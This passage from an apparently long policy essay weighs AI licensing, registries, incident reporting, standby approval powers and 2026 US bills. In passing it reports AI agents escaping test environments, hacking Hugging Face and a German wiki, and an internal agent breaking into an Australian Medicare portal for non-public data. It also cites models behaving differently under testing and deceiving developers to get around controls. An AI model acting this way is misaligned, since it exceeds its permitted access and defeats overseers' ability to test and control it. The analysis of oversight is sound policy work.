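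That calculation assumes the government would keep using its improvised powers rarely. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* predicts more frequent interventions as models become more capable, perhaps including a ban on fully automated AI research. If officials start asking every leading developer to hold back its new models, as one reportedly did in June, the industry will face most of the delay that licensing would cause, without the published rules that would come with it.

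Approval at release would not have stopped models from escaping their test environments, because those incidents happened during evaluation. A licence to train might have covered them, and the White House accord does cover them, but only as a promise. Officials would need to know what happens inside the companies before release to write useful conditions into either the licence or the accord, and in 2026 they learned much of this through voluntary disclosures by the companies.

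## Can registration and reporting keep the option open at lower cost?

Registration and reporting rules would require companies to disclose what they told officials voluntarily in 2026, and would cost a small fraction of what licensing would. They can give a government much of the information and some of the practice it needs to regulate well. But most don't let the government stop a model, and they achieve little unless somebody competent reads what the companies send.

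### A national registry

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies volunteer, and can't regulate what they don't know about. In July 2023, Hadfield, a legal scholar, joined Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national registry. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before offering them in the country. The threshold would start just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They argued that the government lacked knowledge about models above that size, but didn't claim that danger began there.

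The developer would disclose how much computation and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The government would keep the information confidential and could penalise a developer for leaving things out or lying. Hadfield expects the burden to be small, which is plausible because a company that has just trained a model should know all this already. If a filing cost $50,000 (an invented figure), it would add 0.3% to the cost of the $17m training run that a follower might carry out five years into a plateau, compared with 30% for the invented licence application.

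Customers would help enforce the rule. Under Hadfield's plan, a business that buys access to a model would have to check that the model is registered, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Foreign developers would then have to register if they wanted business customers. The government could also stop a model by suspending its registration, possibly within minutes if customers' software checked the registry at every request.

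The power to suspend registrations brings the registry close to a licence, except that a developer can sell its model until officials object instead of waiting for their approval. A registry therefore avoids most of the delay that makes an idle regime expensive. But officials who can suspend any registration need the same legal limits as officials who can refuse a licence. Hadfield suggests using the power if one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers haven't tested for. That might be wise, but it would take the other developers' products off the market without evidence against any of them. If the law set no standard of evidence and allowed no quick appeal, officials could treat every registered model as the Commerce Department treated Fable 5.

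The registry would also miss some of the most worrying models. Developers register models to sell them, so a model used only internally might never appear. Criminals would also download open models whether or not they were registered.

### When filing amounts to approval

China shows how easily registration can turn into licensing. It has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots, and a company generally has to complete a filing before it offers a chatbot to the public. A draft security standard from 2024, which Hadfield describes as governing the licensing of models, requires a model to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank. A company whose chatbot fails can't file the result and launch anyway, so this is an approval regime in the sense used here. Similarly, pesticide manufacturers in the United States must "register" their products, but can't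 sell them until the Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed them.

China's internet regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. An approval regime can therefore handle hundreds of applications if the test is standardised. But much of the Chinese test concerns political content, and officials know in advance which answers to forbid. Nobody has a set of questions that can reliably test whether a model could help to start an epidemic or would deceive its developer, so a Western regulator couldn't match that speed by copying the method.

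Anyone who wants to keep a registry from becoming an approval regime should state in the law that a developer may proceed as soon as it has filed.

### The reporting rule that Commerce dropped

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to carry out the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order. Developers would have reported to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Winter and Bullock measure the burden by the occasional email a company would send, which leaves out the safety testing behind it. But the order didn't specify which tests to run, so a company could mostly report what it was doing anyway. This kept the burden low, but officials might have struggled to compare companies' results.

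The rule's weak point was its legal basis, not opposition from the companies. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and some conservatives objected that the act didn't cover reporting requirements of this kind. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order. A reporting duty enacted by Congress would have been harder to drop.

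The same bureau sent Anthropic the export-control letter in June 2026. If it had been receiving reports for two years, its officials might have known how Fable 5's safeguards compared with those of other models, which was the main issue in the dispute. But they might have ignored the reports, since the bureau sent the letter even though CAISI had tested the same safeguards, with results Anthropic described as favourable.

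### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As passed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500m in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1m per violation. Winter and Bullock note that such laws mostly require documents like those frontier companies were already publishing voluntarily, so the extra cost is low.

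*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California wants these duties to produce evidence that improves later decisions. California's law is therefore a real example of the option-value argument.

In its first year, the law missed important evidence. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). By August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, wanted California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026,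 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Another difficulty is that companies write the frameworks they have to follow. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law helped, because without a published commitment outsiders would have had nothing to check OpenAI's conduct against. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less next time.

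New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with over $500m in annual revenue to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. A $1m fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and trivial for the largest.

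A revenue threshold suits a plateau well, because cheaper chips wouldn't push a start-up over $500m in revenue. But a company can build a capable model before it earns much. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about the $100m training-cost threshold in SB 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6m on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is safer when covered companies have to file some paperwork than when they have to wait for permission.

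The EU asks for more in its Code of Practice, under which a developer writes a detailed safety and security framework and a report on how each model complies with it, then sends some of this material to the AI Office. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, so the AI Office could act on an alarming report without waiting for a new law, which no American state office can do under the laws in this table.

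| Arrangement | Who files | What they disclose | Maximum penalty | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's registry (proposed) | Developers of models above a size threshold | Training, tests and known risks, in confidence | No amount proposed | Yes, by suspending registration |
| SB 53 | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500m revenue | A public framework; incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation | No |
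| RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500m revenue | Registration; a public framework; incidents within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers using over 10^25 operations | A framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Yes, after release |
| Chinese filing | Companies offering chatbots to the public | Security test results | Varies with the violation | Yes, before release |

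### Three months to hear about a break-in

An incident in Australia shows what reporting deadlines can and can't do. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

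OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

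News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then waited at least 29 before telling anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took another nine to pass the news on. A 72-hour reporting deadline, starting when the company found the breach, would have saved about 26 days. Saving more would require a law that makes companies monitor their agents while they run, and a staffed government office to receive reports.

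OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. He also said the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The same delay would matter much more if the agent had left itself a way back in, or if other agents were attacking other portals by the same method.

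None of the American state laws was designed for a breach like this. It probably wouldn't have counted as loss of control under SB 53, because nobody was hurt, and a report to California wouldn't automatically have reached Canberra. Hadfield's model registry might not have covered the agent, because OpenAI wasn't selling it. Hadfield also proposes registering individual agents, so that people who deal with one can find out who is responsible for it. That would help with an agent that signs contracts, but not with one that breaks into a portal without identifying itself.

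The breach led the Australian government to announce plans for an AI safety regulator on 10 November, less than two months after it learned of the problem. The regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government doesn't plan to introduce AI safety legislation until 2027, so giving the regulator legal powers will take much longer. Reporting can start this process sooner, but it doesn't speed up the later steps.

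Governments also have to decide how serious an incident must be before companies have to report it. The Australian review recommended considering a duty that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That is much broader than California's definition, and it would cover near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. But a company that runs billions of agent tasks could have a great many minor incidents to report. A sensible rule might require a prompt report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, and a periodic summary of other incidents.

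### Standards without licences

Some critics of licensing still want a strong regulator. One is Tom Wheeler, who oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves as chair of the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he describes how broadcasters gradually got rid of the public duties attached to their licences but kept the protection from competitors. He also compares open models to pirate radio. His agency once shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter, and running a free AI model is even easier.

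Wheeler would keep the standards and the agency from Sam Altman's 2023 proposal but drop the licence. Companies, government and civil society would write standards for the effects of AI, and the agency would approve and enforce them for every provider. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the Federal Communications Commission's limits on radio emissions, though the commission didn't regulate how the toy worked.

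Such an agency would be less likely than a licensing body to sit idle if models stopped improving, because people would still use AI for fraud and discrimination. Its staff would stay in practice, as Britain's fertility inspectors did. But that work might teach them little about catastrophic risks, and rules for every provider could burden far more small companies than a frontier licence would. The Elmo example also depends on an inspector being able to measure a toy's radio signal in an afternoon. It is much harder to establish what a model would contribute to a future biological attack.

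### Audits and private regulators

Winter and Bullock would add independent audits once reporting rules are in place. An auditor would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. That would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company write its own plan and describe its own compliance. Winter and Bullock consider the burden fairly small if the rules protect trade secrets. An audit still has to finish in time to be useful, and the White House accord sets no deadline for its auditors. During a plateau, a government could reduce the expense by requiring a full audit only when a company makes a major change.

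Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would go further and create a market in private regulators. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several firms to work out the necessary tests and safeguards, and every developer would have to hire one of these firms and meet its requirements. The government would check whether the firms were achieving the result, and a firm that failed could lose its licence and all its customers.

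This is attractive because private firms can pay market salaries and raise capital to invent better tests, which governments find difficult. American securities regulation already works partly this way. A private body, FINRA, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve them. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some critics think it has become much like a government agency.

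Developers might hire whichever private regulator was most lenient. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator risks losing its licence, and that public regulators are open to capture too. But the threat of losing a licence depends on the government being able to detect failure. It can count car crashes, but during a plateau in which AI causes no harm, a careless private regulator would have the same clean record as a careful one.

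Private regulators may also have too few customers. If five frontier developers shared three regulators, suspending one might leave two developers with nobody to certify them, so the government would hesitate to do it. A plateau in capabilities would help, because developers catching up to the frontier would enlarge the market.

Dean Ball's version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is voluntary. A developer that opts in and meets a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Certification would cover the whole company, partly because developers now update models almost weekly and a threshold based on a single model soon goes out of date. A newcomer could enter the market without anyone's permission, so the scheme avoids the worst harm of an idle regime. But unless the private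 standards were demanding, the legal protection might make AI companies less careful, as it seems to have done with makers of medical devices.

### Who reads the reports?

New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office is part of the state's financial regulator and will receive the incident reports, while a new unit under the attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An office this new will have trouble judging a technical report from a company with thousands of engineers.

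Winter and Bullock think that states generally lack the capacity to handle sensitive reports securely or make use of them. They would have states require publication, so that academics and campaigners can read the reports, and leave confidential reports to the federal government. With no federal reporting duty in place, a cheaper fix is for states to share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. This would reduce duplication, but someone would still need the expertise to understand the reports. The head of the Australian Computer Society raised the same problem with the Australian government's plans, asking where the capable professionals were.

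An unread report may be worse than none if it persuades people that officials are watching. The same is true of whistleblower protections that are narrower than they appear. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks. Late amendments narrowed the protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who notices a problem outside their job might wrongly assume that the law covers them. This matters because whistleblowers are one of the few checks on a company that files a misleading report. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill that would protect any warning about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has not broken a law.

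Critics of regulation fear instead that light duties will grow into heavy ones, and New York gives them some evidence. Before the RAISE Act took effect, a successor was proposed that would add audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing resources (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul also said the state could require a "kill switch". The number of similar laws is growing too. Once Illinois's takes effect in 2027, a large developer will have to follow three state laws as well as the EU's.

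But these proposals came after a year in which AI agents hacked several organisations, and legislators who tighten a law in response to new evidence are using the option that the law was meant to preserve. Further tightening would be harder to defend during a plateau with no new incidents. Reporting duties are at least easier to cut back than licences, because fewer companies benefit from keeping them. An established developer gains little advantage when a rival only has to file a report.

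### What the cheaper tools are worth

Registration and reporting meet Fisher's condition that a government must learn something while it waits. Regular test results would show officials whether models were approaching a dangerous capability. If progress had plateaued, the results would also help show when the plateau was ending, perhaps before the public noticed, because developers test models before releasing them. The people who read the reports would also have a reason to keep their skills current.

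The invented example from earlier allows a rough estimate of what a reporting rule would save. It assumed a 5% yearly chance of a surprise costing $20bn a year. If the rule let the response begin 26 days earlier, as a 72-hour deadline might have done in Australia, it would save 0.05 × $20bn × 26/365, or about $71m a year. If it covered 15 developers and cost each of them $2m a year, the total cost would be $30m, less than half the saving. If a plateau lowered the chance of a surprise to 1%, the saving would fall to $14m, and the rule would cost more than it saved unless the reports had other uses. A revenue threshold that left only five developers covered would reduce the cost to $10m, which is below even that smaller saving.

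This assumes that the government has trained staff who use the 26 days and can act at the end of them. Reporting alone doesn't shorten the years it may take to create a power to stop a model. The EU's rules and Hadfield's registry avoid that delay by combining disclosure with a power to intervene, but the American state laws do not.

Even a registry backed by the power to shut models down can't prevent harm on the day of release, or recall an open model once people have downloaded it. To prevent those harms, a government needs the power to block a release beforehand. It could learn of such a danger in advance from a developer's reports, provided the developer had looked for it and described it honestly.

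## Can approval powers be enacted now and switched on later?

A legislature can give the government the power to block a release long before anyone needs it. Under a standby design, the law creates the authority, funds the staff and sets the procedures, but developers need permission only while a stated condition, called the trigger, holds. Passing the law is the slowest part of the lead time, and this design would complete it in advance without making companies apply for licences throughout a plateau. None of the main AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 does exactly this, though several would create emergency powers that work in a similar way. The difficulty is choosing the trigger, because every available one fails in some circumstances.

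### What should switch the power on?

Training computation is the easiest trigger to write into law, but it misses improvements that come from other sources. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and trial-and-error training as well as the original run. It doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering a question, so a developer could make a reasoning model more capable by letting it work longer, without moving the model closer to the threshold.

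The other problem is that cheaper training methods can keep a capable model below the trigger. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m. DeepSeek's base model, whose final training run apparently cost less than $6m, fell far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A standby licence with SB 1047's trigger would therefore not have covered one of the most important models of the period, although nobody has shown that the model was dangerous.

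A compute trigger could fail in two ways if pretraining slowed. Suppose a law required licences once someone used ten times as much computation as today's largest training run. If developers stopped enlarging their runs and improved their models by other methods, the requirement would never take effect, however dangerous the models became. A rule that ended licensing after two years without a larger run would be worse, because licensing would end even if developers had only changed methods, which many people mistook for a plateau in 2024 and 2025. In a real plateau, a fixed threshold would instead apply too broadly, covering more and more developers behind the frontier as chips got cheaper.

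Measured capability is closer to what the government cares about. A law might require licences once any model gives a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon in a specified test. But tests go out of date, and a model may score below its full ability because the testers didn't draw it out or because the model behaves differently when tested. A developer running its own tests would also have a reason not to test thoroughly. And there is no agreed way to measure some dangers, including loss of control and AI's progress at improving itself, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of a policy proposal from OpenAI.

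Another option is to look at the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this "entity-based" approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. It would work better for a company like DeepSeek, which spent much more on staff, chips and failed experiments than on a single training run. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A developer above the compute threshold counts as "large" if, over three years, it both had more than $50m in revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI development. A laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would therefore not count as large.

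Company size helps identify which companies to regulate, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to regulate them. A large company usually stays large through a plateau in AI progress, so a licensing requirement based on size alone would usually stay in force too.

Incidents are harder to dispute, but a law triggered only by deaths would take effect too late. Near misses give earlier warning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Companies would have to report such incidents, but the government could still act only on much larger dangers. Defining an incident can also take years. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure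 still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The most flexible trigger is an official's finding that a model is too dangerous. The official can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the law was written, but this trigger is also the easiest to abuse. The June letter about Fable 5 was based on such a finding.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A legislature also has to decide how easily the trigger should go off. In the invented example from earlier, each surprise cost society $10bn while trained staff responded, and live approval cost $1bn a year. Suppose that a working trigger switches approval on in time to prevent the $10bn loss, and that a false alarm causes a year of unnecessary approval. A sensitive trigger misses 10% of dangers and has a 30% chance of a false alarm in a year without a danger, while a strict trigger misses 60% of dangers but has only a 2% chance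 of a false alarm.

The expected cost per year is the chance of a surprise times the miss rate times $10bn, plus the chance of no surprise times the false-alarm rate times $1bn. The table leaves out staff costs because they are the same under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | 1% yearly chance of a surprise | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who respond after a surprise | $0.10bn | $0.50bn | $1.00bn |
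| Standby power, strict trigger | $0.08bn | $0.32bn | $0.62bn |
| Standby power, sensitive trigger | $0.31bn | $0.34bn | $0.37bn |
| Live approval | $1.00bn | $1.00bn | $1.00bn |

At a 5% chance, the two triggers cost about the same, and either is much cheaper than live approval. At 10%, the sensitive trigger is clearly better. But at 1%, which might describe a plateau in AI progress, the sensitive trigger costs three times as much as having no trigger, because it keeps switching on licensing when it isn't needed. A trigger suited to rapid progress therefore needs adjusting if progress slows.

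Nobody knows the real miss rate of any AI trigger, so a legislature can't use these figures to choose one. The example also assumes that officials keep responding. After two or three false alarms they may hesitate, and they would then miss real dangers even with a sensitive trigger.

### The bills in Congress

The proposals of 2026 range from reporting requirements to licensing. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1m a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft gave the government no comparable way to stop a model in an emergency.

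The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It would add a public register of large developers, licensed private auditors for the very largest, and emergency orders. It would also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

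Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. As Stan reported in September, it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework of six principles, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The principles include a federal role in testing but do not specify what happens when a model fails.

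The newest proposals are the strictest. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act that promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had turned it into a full draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, is a full licensing bill because it would require approval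 before any advanced model's release.

| Proposal | Strongest power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks, with fines | Draft from June; the FRONTIER Act developed its frontier rules |
| Cantwell's framework | Federal testing | Principles |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary emergency orders | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it |
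| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Blocking some unsafe models | No text published as of September |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and standards, with power to block | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Announced on 3 December |

None of these bills is law, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. But overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any bill he opposes will need many Republican votes. Of the three most detailed bills, SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two have none. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

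SAFE works like a standby law triggered by a date. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. That gives the government time to hire people and write standards, but at the recent rate of progress, the time horizons that METR measures would grow about 18-fold over the same period.

A delay like this is more dangerous if Congress also overrides state laws. Khan warns that if state rules stop applying before the federal replacement works, nobody regulates in the meantime. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and the original FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting. The three newest texts would all leave stronger state laws in place, as the groups that wrote to the Senate with ARI in September had asked.

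### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, contains the most developed standby power in these bills. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding.

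Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. A licensed auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

This design would cost companies almost nothing while models were harmless, because nobody would have to apply for approval. Unlike a recall, it could stop an open model before its release if the warning came in time.

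However, the protections for companies are weaker than they look. A provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the 18 days of restrictions in June, and a final order could then add 90 days before the secretary had to renew it. The trigger is also loosely worded. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A government lawyer could argue that any model with a foreseeable chance of causing a disaster poses a "present" risk, even if the disaster is years away.

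The disaster, however, must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal fell far below that threshold. Officials might hear about a series of such break-ins and still have no power to act under Section 8 until they could foresee something much worse.

It's unclear how Section 8 would have applied to Fable 5. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available, so Anthropic could have pointed out that other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities. But the bill's separate exemption for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than an AI model. The secretary could have cited that to argue that Fable 5 wasn't excused just because other models posed the same risk. At least both sides would have had to argue this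 before a judge.

Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop them from using export controls for the same purpose. But they could still avoid the hearing by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival.

Making a new power exclusive can leave the government with less power than before if the new power is narrow. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, raised a similar worry. The bill used much the same threshold of 50 deaths or injuries or $1bn of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than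 it is now.

### Compulsory review without a veto

OpenAI proposed a lighter design in June. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't block any of them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests. Compared with that proposal, Anthropic's October draft looks like a retreat.

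OpenAI's design suits a plateau well because the deadline limits how long a harmless model can be delayed and the developer knows the latest possible release date in advance. The developer may still have to pay for the evaluation, and Khan notes that OpenAI didn't specify who would pay or where the threshold would be.

The weakness of this review is that its quality depends on CAISI's capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deadline is one month, a proper review takes six testers the whole month, and CAISI has 30 testers. It can then review five models a month. If companies submit eight in the same month, three will be released unexamined. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could release its model at a busy time or lobby against CAISI's budget, which attracts much less attention than lobbying against a safety law.

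During a plateau, the queue might grow as followers caught up, but CAISI could clear it by giving only a brief check to models that resembled earlier ones. The end of a plateau would be harder to handle, because several companies might adopt a new method at once and submit unfamiliar models within weeks of each other. CAISI would need spare testers for that, and legislators may be tempted to cut them while the agency has little to do. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be quicker and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI wants.

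A review that can't block a release still produces evidence that could trigger a standby power. If CAISI found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order based on that finding, under something like Section 8. The compulsory review keeps the testers in practice and makes the secretary more likely to hear about a danger before release, while the emergency order supplies the power to stop the model. But the developer can still release the model if the secretary is unwilling to act.

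### Would a dormant power still work?

A legal power is of little use if nobody is ready to exercise it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that the bill creates its main regulator, an under secretary for AI security, in a single line of the definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including standards for safety frameworks and for licensing auditors. A standby law should at least set a minimum staff and budget, since those are the first things cut when a regulator has little to do.

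Officials would also need to practise. They could rehearse an order once a year with a willing developer, checking who receives the warning and how quickly the company can respond. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the neglected inbox that slowed Australia's response to the Medicare breach.

Developers have to be ready too, because an order to switch off a model achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It makes sense to pair this requirement with a standby power. Compliance is probably cheap for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but the requirement can't work for open models that people have already downloaded.

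Even a well-prepared official may hesitate to switch on licensing, because companies will complain about the immediate costs and nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. An automatic trigger would avoid this hesitation, but companies would learn to stay just below it. A reasonable compromise is to start licensing automatically when a test result or near miss meets the stated condition, unless the secretary publishes reasons for declining. The secretary could still stop a false alarm from triggering licensing, but ignoring a real one would be more embarrassing.

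Informal pressure could also undermine a dormant law. According to a Center for American Progress analysis, Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration gave it the "green light". Officials who can get a delay by asking have little reason to use a law that requires written findings and a hearing. Section 8 wouldn't clearly prevent this, because the company can call its cooperation voluntary. Congress could require officials to record and later publish such requests, which would at least show how often the government bypassed the law.

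### Switching it off again

It makes sense for the law to stay in force much longer than the emergency orders issued under it. An order restricts a company's business every day, so it should expire quickly unless officials can justify it again, as in Section 8. The dormant power is far less of a burden, and passing it again could take years. If Congress set the whole law to expire after five years, the power might lapse just before a long plateau ended.

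Scheduled reviews are a second option. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years and publish the result. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would work well during a plateau, because the regulator could exempt developers of harmless models itself but would need Congress to extend the rules to more developers. It would work badly if new methods needed less computation. If a future company like DeepSeek produced a dangerous model with a thirtieth of the threshold computation, the regulator couldn't bring it under the rules without a new law.

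A threshold could also rise automatically. In the earlier example of a $5m application, computation became 30% cheaper each year, so the application made up a growing share of the cost of a run at the threshold. Raising the threshold by 43% a year would keep that share at 5%, since 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1. After five years the threshold would be about six times as high.

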